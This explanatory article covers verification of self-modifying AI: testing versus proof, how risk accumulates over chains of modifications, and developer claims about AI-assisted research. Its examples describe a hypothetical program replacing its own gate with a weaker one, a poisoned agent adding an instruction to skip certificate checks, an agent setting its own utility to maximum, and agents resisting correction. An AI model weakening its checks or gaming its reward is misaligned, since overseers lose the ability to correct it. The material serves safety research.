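# Verifying how a self-modifying AI will behave in the far future: statistical testing and formal proof

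## What it means to verify a system that rewrites itself

A self-modifying AI system can change its own program or build the program that replaces it. Verifying such a system means finding good grounds, before anyone relies on it, for believing that it and its later versions will keep to a stated rule. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark define verification broadly to include any method that gives strong grounds for expecting a system to meet formally stated constraints. Under that definition, both statistical tests and mathematical proofs can count as verification.

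A self-modifying program might manage a company's archive. It copies files between disks and deletes spare copies when space runs short. It must never delete the last readable copy of a file unless the file's owner has asked it to. The program has three parts: a storage routine that copies and deletes files, a generator that proposes new versions of the program, and a checker that installs or discards each proposal. A proposal may change the storage routine, perhaps to free space faster, or it may change the generator or the checker.

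*Self-modification* is any change that a system makes to its own code, tools, decision procedure or weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network). It also includes building a replacement for itself. The version now running is the *incumbent*, and the version that would replace it is the *successor*. A *gate* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed modification, such as the checker in the archive program. The rule about last copies becomes a *specification* once somebody has stated it exactly, which includes deciding whether a file is readable if nobody has the password. A *failure* is behaviour that violates the specification, and a failure that nobody can undo is *catastrophic*. Losing the last copy of a file is catastrophic in this sense, however small the loss.

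Suppose the designers carefully build a first gate that installs a successor only if its storage routine counts the copies of a file on the disks before each deletion. Eleven harmless modifications pass. The twelfth leaves the storage routine unchanged but replaces the gate with a faster one, which the designers never see and which requires only that the routine look up the number of copies in an index. The old gate accepts this modification because it checks only the storage routine. The twelfth version never loses a file, and no file goes missing for months. Then the fortieth modification introduces a storage routine that relies on the index and refreshes it once an hour. The faster gate accepts it, and within the hour the program deletes both copies of a contract, because at each deletion the index still lists the other copy.

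### How far ahead a claim reaches

The *horizon* of a claim is how far ahead it reaches, measured either in running time or in number of modifications. An archive program may run for ten years without modification, which is a long horizon in time but zero in modifications. Another program might install five hundred successors over a weekend.

If a program's code stays fixed, only its surroundings change. For example, the company that runs it buys new disks, or the files get bigger. When a system modifies itself repeatedly, the program changes too, so evidence about an early version may describe code that no longer runs. Russell and colleagues cite the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, whose developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification and so obtained a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. That guarantee doesn't expire as long as the hardware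 behaves as the proof assumes, but it applies only to the exact code they checked, so an edited kernel needs its own proof.

Let P₀ be the program the designers wrote, P₁ its successor, and so on. Each Pₙ contains a gate Gₙ, and Pₙ₊₁ comes into operation only if Gₙ accepts it. A claim about one version has the form "P₀ obeys the specification for as long as it runs". A claim about the future of the whole system has the form "for every n, and for every sequence of successors that the gates could accept, Pₙ obeys the specification". This covers programs that do not exist, most of which never will. In the story above, the claim about a single version is true of P₁₂, but the claim about its descendants is false.

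*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that revise themselves, makes a similar distinction between three questions. The first is whether an individual update meets the requirements under declared test conditions. The second is whether the requirements still hold after later versions inherit the update and build on it. The third is how revising the improvement mechanism affects later updates and the checks on them. Each question needs its own evidence. For the archive program, a good test result for a new storage routine would more or less answer the first question for that update, but it would not show what happens when the program replaces its generator or its gate.

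Developers already make claims of both sorts, and the two can differ. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the assessment issued with the model), dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. On 10 November, it stated in a stock-market filing that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The threshold concerns the speed of research, not obedience to a rule, so the filing is not a safety guarantee. But like a guarantee about a future system, its claim had to rest on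 a trend because nobody could test the future models.

### Sampling and proof

Sampling means running the system on some cases and inferring how it behaves on the rest. For the archive program, testers might build 10,000 simulated archives, let P₀ manage each for a simulated month, and count the files it loses. If it loses none, they may conclude that losses are rare in archives like the simulated ones. Testers do not need to understand how the program works inside, which is a large advantage with neural networks, since nobody can work out their behaviour from the weights. But the sampled cases must resemble the later ones, and there must be enough of them for a rare failure to have a chance of occurring.

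Statistical learning theory makes this reasoning exact. In a typical result, the system's error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of samples, where ε is the error one will tolerate and δ is the risk that the sample was misleading. Russell and colleagues noted that most such bounds apply to somewhat unrealistic settings, for instance where every case comes independently from one fixed source, and that even there a meaningful guarantee requires a prohibitively large sample.

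Proof derives a statement about all cases from a description of the program. Suppose P₀ contains just one instruction that can delete a copy without the owner's request. Suppose also that the program reaches this instruction only after it has locked the file against other deletions and counted at least two readable copies on the disks. Then the argument runs:

1. At the start, every file has at least one readable copy.
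2. A deletion without the owner's request happens only when there are at least two readable copies, so it leaves at least one.
3. No other step removes a readable copy, except at the owner's request.
4. Hence, after any number of steps, every file still has a readable copy unless its owner asked for the file's deletion.

The proof requires no test runs, and its conclusion covers archives that no tester would have thought to simulate. But the conclusion is conditional. In the general form that Russell and colleagues give for such theorems, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ if the environment satisfies assumptions φ. For the archive, φ includes that the disks report their contents correctly and are not all destroyed in the same fire. As they also observe, the correctness of ordinary software is relative to a fixed and known machine. An AI system often has to act in surroundings that its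 designers only partly know, which makes φ much harder to write.

Both methods are hard to apply to later versions, for different reasons. Nobody can run P₅₀₀ today. Testers can examine P₀ to P₃₉ and find no lost file, but these versions are not independent draws from a fixed source. Each version is produced by the one before it and passes through a gate that may itself have changed, and in the example the loss comes after forty clean versions. The nearest substitute for running the later versions is to let copies of the program rewrite themselves in a sealed environment for a few hundred generations, so that each sampled case is a whole chain. This is a real improvement, but the inference now requires the actual chain to resemble the rehearsed ones in its data, computing budget and user demands, and rehearsals reach only as far as someone has had time to run them. A small chance of error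 at each modification may also add up over a long chain.

A proof about P₅₀₀ cannot start from its code, because nobody has written it yet. The natural alternative is to reason about the gate. If one could prove that G₀ accepts only programs that obey the specification and contain a gate at least as strict as G₀, the same step-by-step argument would cover every version, including those not yet written. This would be difficult, because the gate must establish facts about a successor that may reason as powerfully as it does. Russell and colleagues warn that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot establish in the obvious way that a similar system is reliable without becoming inconsistent.

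### From Good's machine to an open problem

The idea of machines that improve machines is much older than the concern about verifying them. Russell and colleagues cite a 1965 article by the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and a 1993 symposium paper by Vernor Vinge on what he called the coming technological singularity. Both discussed the consequences of such machines more than how to verify them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Pu and colleagues cite in a 2006 version, is a theoretical design that rewrites its own software only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

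In 2008–09 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence considered the long-term future of the field. Its members were generally sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement, but felt that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems would be valuable. Papers by Nik Weaver in 2013 and by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in 2014 addressed the logical question of how an agent might trust its own reasoning or that of a successor.

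The 2016 paper put these strands on a general research agenda. Russell and colleagues drafted it with input from participants in a 2015 conference, and it became the basis of an open letter that drew over 8,000 signatures. Most of its verification topics would have been familiar to any software engineer. The one topic it singles out as distinctive to the long term is whether anyone can verify systems that modify or improve themselves, "possibly many times in succession". Russell and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear whether or how anyone could overcome the logical obstacle, or whether other verification methods of similar strength would meet the same problem.

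### Self-modification in late 2026

Ten years later, modest forms of self-modification are ordinary engineering. Pu and colleagues describe systems built around large language models that make lasting changes to their own prompts, memories, tools and workflows. In one example, a coding agent keeps submitting untested patches. The agent can add an instruction to its own prompt that requires tests before submission, which changes how it works without changing its weights. It can also revise the rule that selects its training examples, so that later versions learn from more corrected mistakes. Or it can revise the procedure for changing such rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. Only this last change meets the survey's definition of recursive self-improvement, in which a system also revises and reuses the mechanism that produces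 its future revisions. In all three cases, people outside the agent keep the acceptance criteria fixed, a protection that the archive program lacks.

An experiment has already produced inherited faults like those in the archive story. Pu and colleagues report work by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can edit both its own improvement procedure and a second agent that does the tasks. The experimenters poisoned the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks that weren't part of the poisoning, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. The experiment shows that a bad modification can persist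 after the conditions that produced it are gone, but because it was a single experiment with a deliberate attack, it doesn't show how often this happens unprovoked.

The larger and less tidy case is AI that does part of the research behind the next AI. Most of the figures come from the developers. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude writes 80% of its code and that human review, the gate in the vocabulary above, had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September the company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Benchmark scores have risen too. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one test in 2024 and had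 saturated the test fifteen months later. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark results may not reflect how much of the real work companies have automated.

Outside checks are scarce, and *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the non-profit evaluator had access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and it attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic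 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main driver. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

People still take part in building each new Claude model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the limits would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to advance the next ones, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario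 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once full self-improvement took off, in which case the 14-day waits would total twelve weeks.

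## Does a small risk at each modification add up to near-certain failure?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that a self-modifying AI needs something like mathematical proof, because small risks add up over a long chain of modifications. The idea began with computer chips. In a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) observed that engineers who want to be sure of a chip with 155 million transistors, which nobody can patch after manufacture, use a formal proof that people guide and a machine checks. A proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten if a machine checks every step, whereas a human reader would probably miss an error. The theorem provers of the time could not design and verify a whole chip unaided, because the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially. Yudkowsky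 suggested that an AI might combine human inventiveness with machine reliability when it modifies its own code, and so keep its goals stable through many modifications.

He stated the argument about accumulating risk more directly in online comments in 2012 and 2013, and in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post that introduced his research with Herreshoff. It has four premises:

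1. The system will modify itself very many times. Yudkowsky's usual figure is a billion.
2. If statistical testing decides which modifications to accept, each one carries some conditionally independent chance of corrupting the system's goals. That is, the chance remains however well the earlier modifications went.
3. Over enough modifications, such chances add up to near certainty.
4. Proof adds no such chance at each modification. If the axioms (the statements that the proof takes for granted) are true, the conclusion is true as well, for the billionth modification as much as for the first.

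Yudkowsky concluded that testing is unsuitable for modifications that could cause a catastrophic failure, for instance by changing how the system represents its goals. He also concluded that something like proof may suit some of these modifications, but said explicitly that he was not claiming absolute safety.

If each of N modifications carries the same independent risk p of failure, the system gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. With a billion modifications and a risk of one in a million each, pN is 1,000, and the chance of getting through them all is about e^(−1000), or 5 × 10^(−435). If the risk is one in ten billion each, pN is 0.1 and the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5%.

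| Risk at each modification | Failure within 500 modifications | Within 1 million | Within 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05% | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.000005% | 0.01% | 9.5% |

So a billion modifications do not by themselves make failure nearly certain. But to keep the total risk at 1%, each modification could carry a risk of only about one in a hundred billion, and confirming a risk that small would take an enormous number of tests.

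### Flaws that share a cause

The product in this calculation holds even if the risks depend on one another. Let pₙ be the probability that modification n corrupts the goals, given that all the earlier ones went well. The chance of surviving N modifications is then exactly (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). Failure becomes nearly certain if these conditional risks have a large sum. A sum of 3 leaves less than a 5% chance of survival. Assuming independence prevents pₙ from falling as successes accumulate, and the critics attacked this effect of the assumption.

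One participant in the discussion objected that flawed modifications cannot be independent, since they probably come from the same flaw in the system's design. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a gate has a flaw that lets through a corrupting modification once in every 100,000 modifications, and a 90% chance that it has none. Before anyone knows which is the case, each modification carries a risk of one in a million, as in the middle row of the table. Yet the chance of failure over a billion modifications is only about 10%, because a gate without the flaw never fails.

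Early successes are also informative here. If the flaw ruined every second modification, ten clean ones would cut the probability that it is present from 10% to about 0.01%. If it acts once in 100,000 times, ten clean modifications barely change that probability, and 100,000 of them reduce it only to about 4%. The participant who raised the objection conceded that early successes reveal little about flaws that act rarely. Someone also has to recognise which modifications are clean. Anyone keeping a tally for the archive program would have counted its twelfth modification, which weakened the gate, as a success.

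I.i.d. luck is only one source of risk, but it is hard to eliminate from testing. If testers draw fresh cases for every modification, each draw is a new, independent chance to miss a fault and let a bad modification pass. If they reuse the old cases, all the modifications share the luck of one draw, but the generator may learn to produce programs that do well on those cases and badly elsewhere. Either way, the risk also depends on how often the generator proposes something bad. A mediocre gate could be fairly safe when paired with a very good generator, so Yudkowsky's second premise needs both a gate that sometimes errs and a generator that keeps proposing bad modifications.

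Proof replaces many separate risks with one shared risk. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong about something important, the total risk from that source is at most 1%, whether the system modifies itself once or a billion times. This bound doesn't cover hardware faults. In Yudkowsky's argument, this is the main advantage of proof, and it doesn't require certainty about the axioms. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on both AI and program verification, agreed that failures should not be independent but denied that only logic could achieve this. His first choice was a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value.

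### Risks that shrink

Yudkowsky received a simpler reply in the same 2013 exchanges. If the risk is 0.01 at the first modification, 0.001 at the second, 0.0001 at the third and so on, the total chance of failure is below 2%, however many modifications follow. The risks add up to 1/90, or about 1.1%, so a system can carry some risk at every modification and still have almost a 99% chance of never failing.

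A system has a positive chance of never failing if every pₙ is below 1 and their sum is finite. If the sum is infinite, the system is certain to fail eventually. For example, the risks 0.01, 0.01/2, 0.01/3 and so on shrink with each modification but have an infinite sum. This sum grows so slowly, however, that the chance of failure is only about 19% after a billion modifications. For a system with a finite life, the total risk over the modifications it will make matters more than whether an infinite series converges.

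*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) makes the finite sum part of its definition of safe self-improvement. The gate's false acceptance rate at each modification is the probability that it would accept an unsafe proposal. The definition requires these rates to have a finite sum and the corresponding probabilities of accepting good proposals to have an infinite sum. The second condition rules out a gate that meets the first by rejecting everything. A designer can aim at the first condition by fixing an error budget, a total probability of false acceptance to divide among all modifications, but this works only if the gate can stay within the budget.

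Participants disagreed about whether the risks would fall fast enough. The person who proposed the series expected this to happen by default, and compared it to the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time before its growth became more dependable. Another participant doubted that anything would drive the risks down in a self-modifying AI. People or weaker AIs might solve problems for it between modifications, but this would take more help and more time than seemed plausible. The system could also spend its growing computing power on ever stricter checks, but something has to make it do so, and a system that accepts a one-in-ten-billion risk at every modification could skip the stricter checks. It's also far from obvious that checks get easier with practice, because later programs may be larger and stranger than the early ones. In the tenfold series, the risk already has to be as low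 as one in a hundred billion by the tenth modification.

### Repair by later versions

The arithmetic so far treats corrupted goals as permanent. One critic thought this was a mistake because the fourth or tenth version might fix what the original designers got wrong. A half-finished agent might still do well enough, learning more about its intended purpose as it got smarter.

Suppose each modification has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking something, and each later modification has a one-in-ten chance of repairing the damage. Over a billion modifications the system breaks about a thousand times, but each fault lasts for about ten versions, so roughly one version in 100,000 is faulty. That would be excellent for many purposes, but not if a single faulty version can delete the last copy of a file, which no later version can restore.

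Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument replied that the part of the system that finds faults may itself be faulty. If a bug makes the system label good code as buggy, there is no reason to expect the system to correct that bug, and it may well introduce others. Such bugs can matter even if they are rare. Suppose that one fault in a thousand in the example above permanently disables repair. The risk is then one in a billion at each modification, or 63% over a billion modifications.

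Another reply distinguished errors in goals from other errors. An agent may fix its arithmetic because bad arithmetic gets in the way of whatever it wants. But if it has come to want G instead of H, learning that its designers intended H gives it no motive to want H again. I think this is the better reply, although it assumes that the agent has also lost its respect for its designers' intentions. The critic still objected that an intelligent agent's attempts to improve itself are not random.

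The test that checks each modification can itself be faulty, and this has happened in practice. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of a medical deepfake detector that revises itself while in use, reports an acceptance test whose scorer contained a five-character mistake in the order of its inputs. The mistake made the two sides of every comparison tie, so every proposal passed for a whole batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code, and the bug did not affect its scores. In another failure, the detector's operating point (the setting at which it separates fake from genuine) became reversed. Both sides of every later comparison then scored near zero, so the test could hardly distinguish good proposals from bad ones when it was most needed. The researchers built safeguards, and recommend external checks and a verifier simple enough to audit. These cases come from a single project with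 49 runs, so they show that such faults occur but give little evidence of how often.

How faults behave over long chains of modifications is still largely unknown. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, describes how errors accumulate when later updates build on earlier mistakes, but cautions that a shift in an agent's priorities does not by itself establish drift across updates. Researchers have to examine the intermediate versions as well as the last one to identify cumulative harm. Pu and colleagues also consider it an open question whether failures persist or fade.

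### How many modifications are dangerous

Nobody derived the figure of a billion modifications from measurements, and the total number of modifications may be the wrong number to use. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky confined the argument to certain types of modification during some stages of development. Other modifications, such as switching to a faster sorting routine, may be unable to affect the system's goals. If only 500 of a billion modifications could corrupt those goals, at a risk of one in a million each, the total risk is 0.05%.

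But this boundary is hard to draw in advance. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested keeping the thinking and decision algorithms fixed, with the top goal written into the decision algorithm, and letting only a database of beliefs change. The same reader noticed that the goal makes sense only in terms of beliefs, which can change. "Never delete the last readable copy" means something different to a program that has come to believe an index entry is a copy. The boundary is even harder to draw in a neural network, because a round of training can change all the weights at once and there may be no separate part that holds the goals.

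The total risk can be high even with few modifications. Häggström supposes six further generations of Claude, a very short chain by Yudkowsky's standards. At a risk of 1% per generation, the total is about 6%, and at 20% it is about 74%. With so few steps, the total depends almost entirely on the risk per generation, which could be high if each generation bundles thousands of changes.

Fallenstein, who also worked with MIRI, offered Steinhardt a thought experiment in which the modifier can decide how many changes to make. It involves a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a program that reproduces his brain in enough detail to think as he does. The emulation wants to become superintelligent while keeping its values, so that it can save the world. It tries to make billions of mostly small changes to itself, and judges the safety of each by careful but imperfect reasoning. Fallenstein expected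 one of two outcomes. The emulation might end up with very different values, or stop functioning. Or it might work out how much confidence each change requires, realise that ordinary reasoning can't supply it, and not make the billions of changes. Formally verified proofs were the only way Fallenstein knew for a person to become confident enough in most of the changes.

The example makes the accumulation argument vivid because Steinhardt is intelligent, well-meaning and motivated to be careful, yet would still not have an error rate as low as one in a hundred billion. But Fallenstein's two outcomes are predictions, and they leave out some precautions. The emulated Steinhardt could keep an unmodified copy of himself to question each new version, and restore the old one if he disliked the answers. This would catch crude changes of value, but after enough improvements the original might no longer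 be able to follow the answers. Steinhardt did not think the thought experiment described their disagreement well. He mainly objected that the case for MIRI's logical research was very abstract, and that the concrete examples he knew from AI and program analysis pointed the other way.

### Agents that choose their own modifications

So far the risk of a modification has been an assumed number. We can use formal models of agents to derive it from how the agent makes decisions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied an agent that chooses, at every time step, both an action in the world and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it will follow at the next step. A utility function scores each step from 0 to 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the score once for every step of delay, so later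 scores count for less and the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

The results depend on how the agent evaluates its future. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, so it does best to install one that gives every situation a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, uses it to set its own utility permanently to 1, and stops trying to win at chess. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will keep following its present policy. It therefore rates a harmless modification and a ruinous one equally, and may make the ruinous one by accident.

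A "realistic" agent predicts what its modified self would do and judges the result by its present utility function. For this agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that every later policy acts as well as the original would have, by the original's standard. If the current policy acts optimally, it would not choose a successor that would act worse in some situation that could arise next, because that would lower the expected total utility. The successor therefore acts optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to each later successor. In the terms used above, pₙ is zero at every step, so the total risk is zero even after a billion modifications.

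This answers the accumulation argument, but only for an agent that always finds the best action and knows how each available modification would change it. The model also assumes that the agent's beliefs about the world and its utilities don't depend on which modifications it has made. The theorem covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, and it does not rule out the chess program tampering with the board so that it shows a win. If the designers specified the wrong utility function, the agent preserves the mistake and resists correction.

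Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed the assumption of perfect rationality. Their main case is an ε-optimiser, an agent whose expected discounted total is at most ε below the best possible. If it may modify itself, the expected loss in value from time t onwards, compared with keeping the original policy, can be as large as

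min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

up to a factor of γ. The derivation takes one line. A loss of δ at time t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ from the standpoint of the start, and the agent's near-optimality limits that quantity to ε. So δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially with t until there is nothing left to lose.

With γ = 0.99, the greatest possible total is 100. Let ε be 0.01, a ten-thousandth of that. In the worst case, the agent switches to a new policy at every step, acts perfectly for 917 steps, and scores zero from then on. A test of the first 900 steps would find nothing wrong. Measured from the start, the agent's total is less than 0.01 below the maximum, because discounting makes everything after step 917 worth less than that.

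Tětek and colleagues found that the losses from other imperfections don't grow in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly, but whose utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), at any time and with or without self-modification. Slightly wrong beliefs can cause a large loss (with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 18 out of 100), but this bound also stays the same. Losses can grow when an agent sometimes chooses worse than it knows how to, whereas these agents never choose a modification that looks worse by their own judgement, which is nearly right.

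These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that an actual agent need not do so badly. Their model lets the agent modify itself in any way at any time, gives people no way to correct the agent, and keeps it separate from its environment. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, the model has no fixed chance of corruption at each step. The exponential loss comes from discounting, because the agent has to be nearly optimal only at the start, when the distant future hardly counts. If every version had to be within ε of optimal from its own time onwards, as measured by the original utility function, the loss could never exceed ε, but someone would have to verify that every version met this condition.

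Losses can accumulate even without discounting or randomness. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers programs whose true score is the number of inputs on which they eventually output 1. The gate can't wait indefinitely, so it counts only the inputs on which a program outputs 1 within T steps, and accepts a successor if this measured score rises. The paper constructs a chain of programs in which the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. With k = 100, this could happen if each of 100 modifications made one slow answer fast and destroyed another slow answer. The true score would halve even though every measurement was correct. The paper recommends occasional re-evaluation with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss. It leaves open how fast the loss can grow if the generator adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

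## What testing by sampling can show about rare and distant failures

In the 2013 discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, Steinhardt objected that many statistical methods give results that amount to proofs, such as that the probability of a failure is at most 10^−100. Others replied that this would take about 10^100 trials. Steinhardt answered that he could estimate the difference between two averages to within 0.01 at that level of confidence with far fewer samples. Both sides were right mathematically, but they were talking about different quantities. Steinhardt's answer was about the *confidence level* of a testing procedure, which limits how often the procedure leads to a false conclusion. At 95% confidence, this happens at most one time in twenty. The others were talking about the system's *failure rate*, the probability that it violates its specification in a single trial.

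Very high confidence is cheap. Suppose testers score each run of a program from 0 to 1, and no run influences another. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average score of n runs differs from the true average by t or more:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Estimating an average to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 runs for 95% confidence and about 1.15 million, only 63 times as many, for a confidence of 1 − 10^−100. But an average accurate to within 0.01 does not distinguish a program that never loses a file from one that loses a file in one run out of a thousand.

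The probabilities of passing independent trials multiply, as they do for modifications in a chain, so a program with a small probability p of failing each trial has only a 5% chance of passing about 3/p trials in a row. Testers who see no failure in 3/p trials can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. For a confidence of 1 − δ, they need about ln(1/δ)/p trials. This number grows in direct proportion to 1/p but only logarithmically with 1/δ.

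| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | For a confidence of 1 − 10^−100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 230 million |
| 5 in 100 billion | 60 billion | 4.6 trillion |
| 1 in 10^100 | 3 × 10^100 | 2.3 × 10^102 |

After 23,000 trials without a failure, testers could state with a confidence of 1 − 10^−100 that a program fails in fewer than 1% of its runs. This is inadequate if a single failure would be catastrophic, because the program could still fail in some runs. One of the replies to Steinhardt includes an exception for certain mathematical claims. If a claim is false, each trial has an independent 50% chance of exposing it, so 333 trials are enough to reach the same confidence that the claim is true.

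If the total risk over a billion modifications is to stay at 5%, each modification can carry a risk of about 5 × 10^−11. If one trial simulates everything a version does between its installation and its replacement, showing with 95% confidence that a version meets this limit takes about 60 billion trials without a failure. At a thousand trials per second, this takes nearly two years per version. A million machines in parallel would cut it to a minute, but testing a billion versions would still take 1,900 years. 95% confidence is also too low for a test that is applied a billion times, because the test would pass about one in twenty of the versions whose failure rate is just above the limit. Raising the confidence to 1 − 5 × 10^−11 would fix this and require only eight times as many trials.

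A short chain needs far fewer trials, but nobody can run even one of them. For Häggström's six generations of Claude, the same 5% allows a risk of about 0.8% per generation, and showing that would take 360 clean trials for each. Every trial would have to reproduce a generation's entire time in service, with perhaps billions of queries a day.

### Aircraft software and the price of evidence

The same arithmetic applies to life-critical software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10^−9 during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure must then be about 10^10 hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years. A good estimate requires more than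 one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

Software testers usually repair a program whenever it fails, so they might use a *reliability growth model* to extrapolate from the trend instead of testing the final version. In one experiment whose data Butler and Finelli used, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one bug had been removed and on 0.08% after six. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure rates. At ten inputs per second, the mission requirement corresponds to 2.8 × 10^−15 failures per input, and the line drops below that level after 23 removals. But a bug has to cause a failure before anyone can remove it, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to do so. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if we generously assume that the straight line continues.

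Butler and Finelli found that the amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs rather than the number of hours, so a system that receives few inputs may need little testing. If it gets one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They thought this was useless for flight control, but it might help with some AI systems. The archive program may decide about deletions only a few times a day, while a simulator could try thousands of decisions a day. However, testers must also judge whether each output is correct, and this often takes longer than producing it. They can quickly check that a file still exists, but an expert may need a week to judge whether a proposed experiment is safe.

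The other classic treatment, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asks what an observer should believe after a perfect test. Their approach is Bayesian, which means that the observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. With a prior that they chose to represent ignorance, t₀ hours without a failure give the program a probability of

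t₀/(t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without one. A thousand clean hours therefore justify even odds on a thousand more, and odds of about one in a thousand on a million more.

An observer who wants to conclude more has to start with a stronger prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini worked out which priors would lead someone to give a program even odds of surviving a million hours after a thousand hours of testing without failure. In one of their examples, the observer has to put the probability of surviving a million hours at 46% before the test starts, so a thousand hours of perfect operation raise it by only four percentage points.

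Experience with the development method might justify such a prior. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we again start from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If we count each modification of the archive program as one use of the same method, then after 39 clean modifications the probability that the fortieth is also clean is 40/41, or about 98%. In the story, the fortieth modification deletes the contract. The same assumptions give a probability of only about 4 in 100 million that the next billion modifications are all clean. The calculation also treats the modifications as independent, with the same chance of success each time. Littlewood and Strigini thought that assumptions of this kind were probably too optimistic even for human development teams.

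They were more sympathetic to gradual improvement, in which engineers change little at a time and leave each version in service long enough to build up a record, but they found this argument weaker for software too. A bad repair can do unlimited harm, and they saw no way to be confident that a repair had done none except to run the repaired program for a long time. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. There was also evidence that reliability eventually stops improving, because a repair becomes as likely to add a fault as to remove one. If a system installs five hundred successors over a weekend, no version stays in service long enough to build up a record.

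In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and noted that cheap computing now lets engineers simulate very long tests. This helps less than one might expect, because other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the *oracle*, the component that judges each output, is right. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence testers can feasibly collect.

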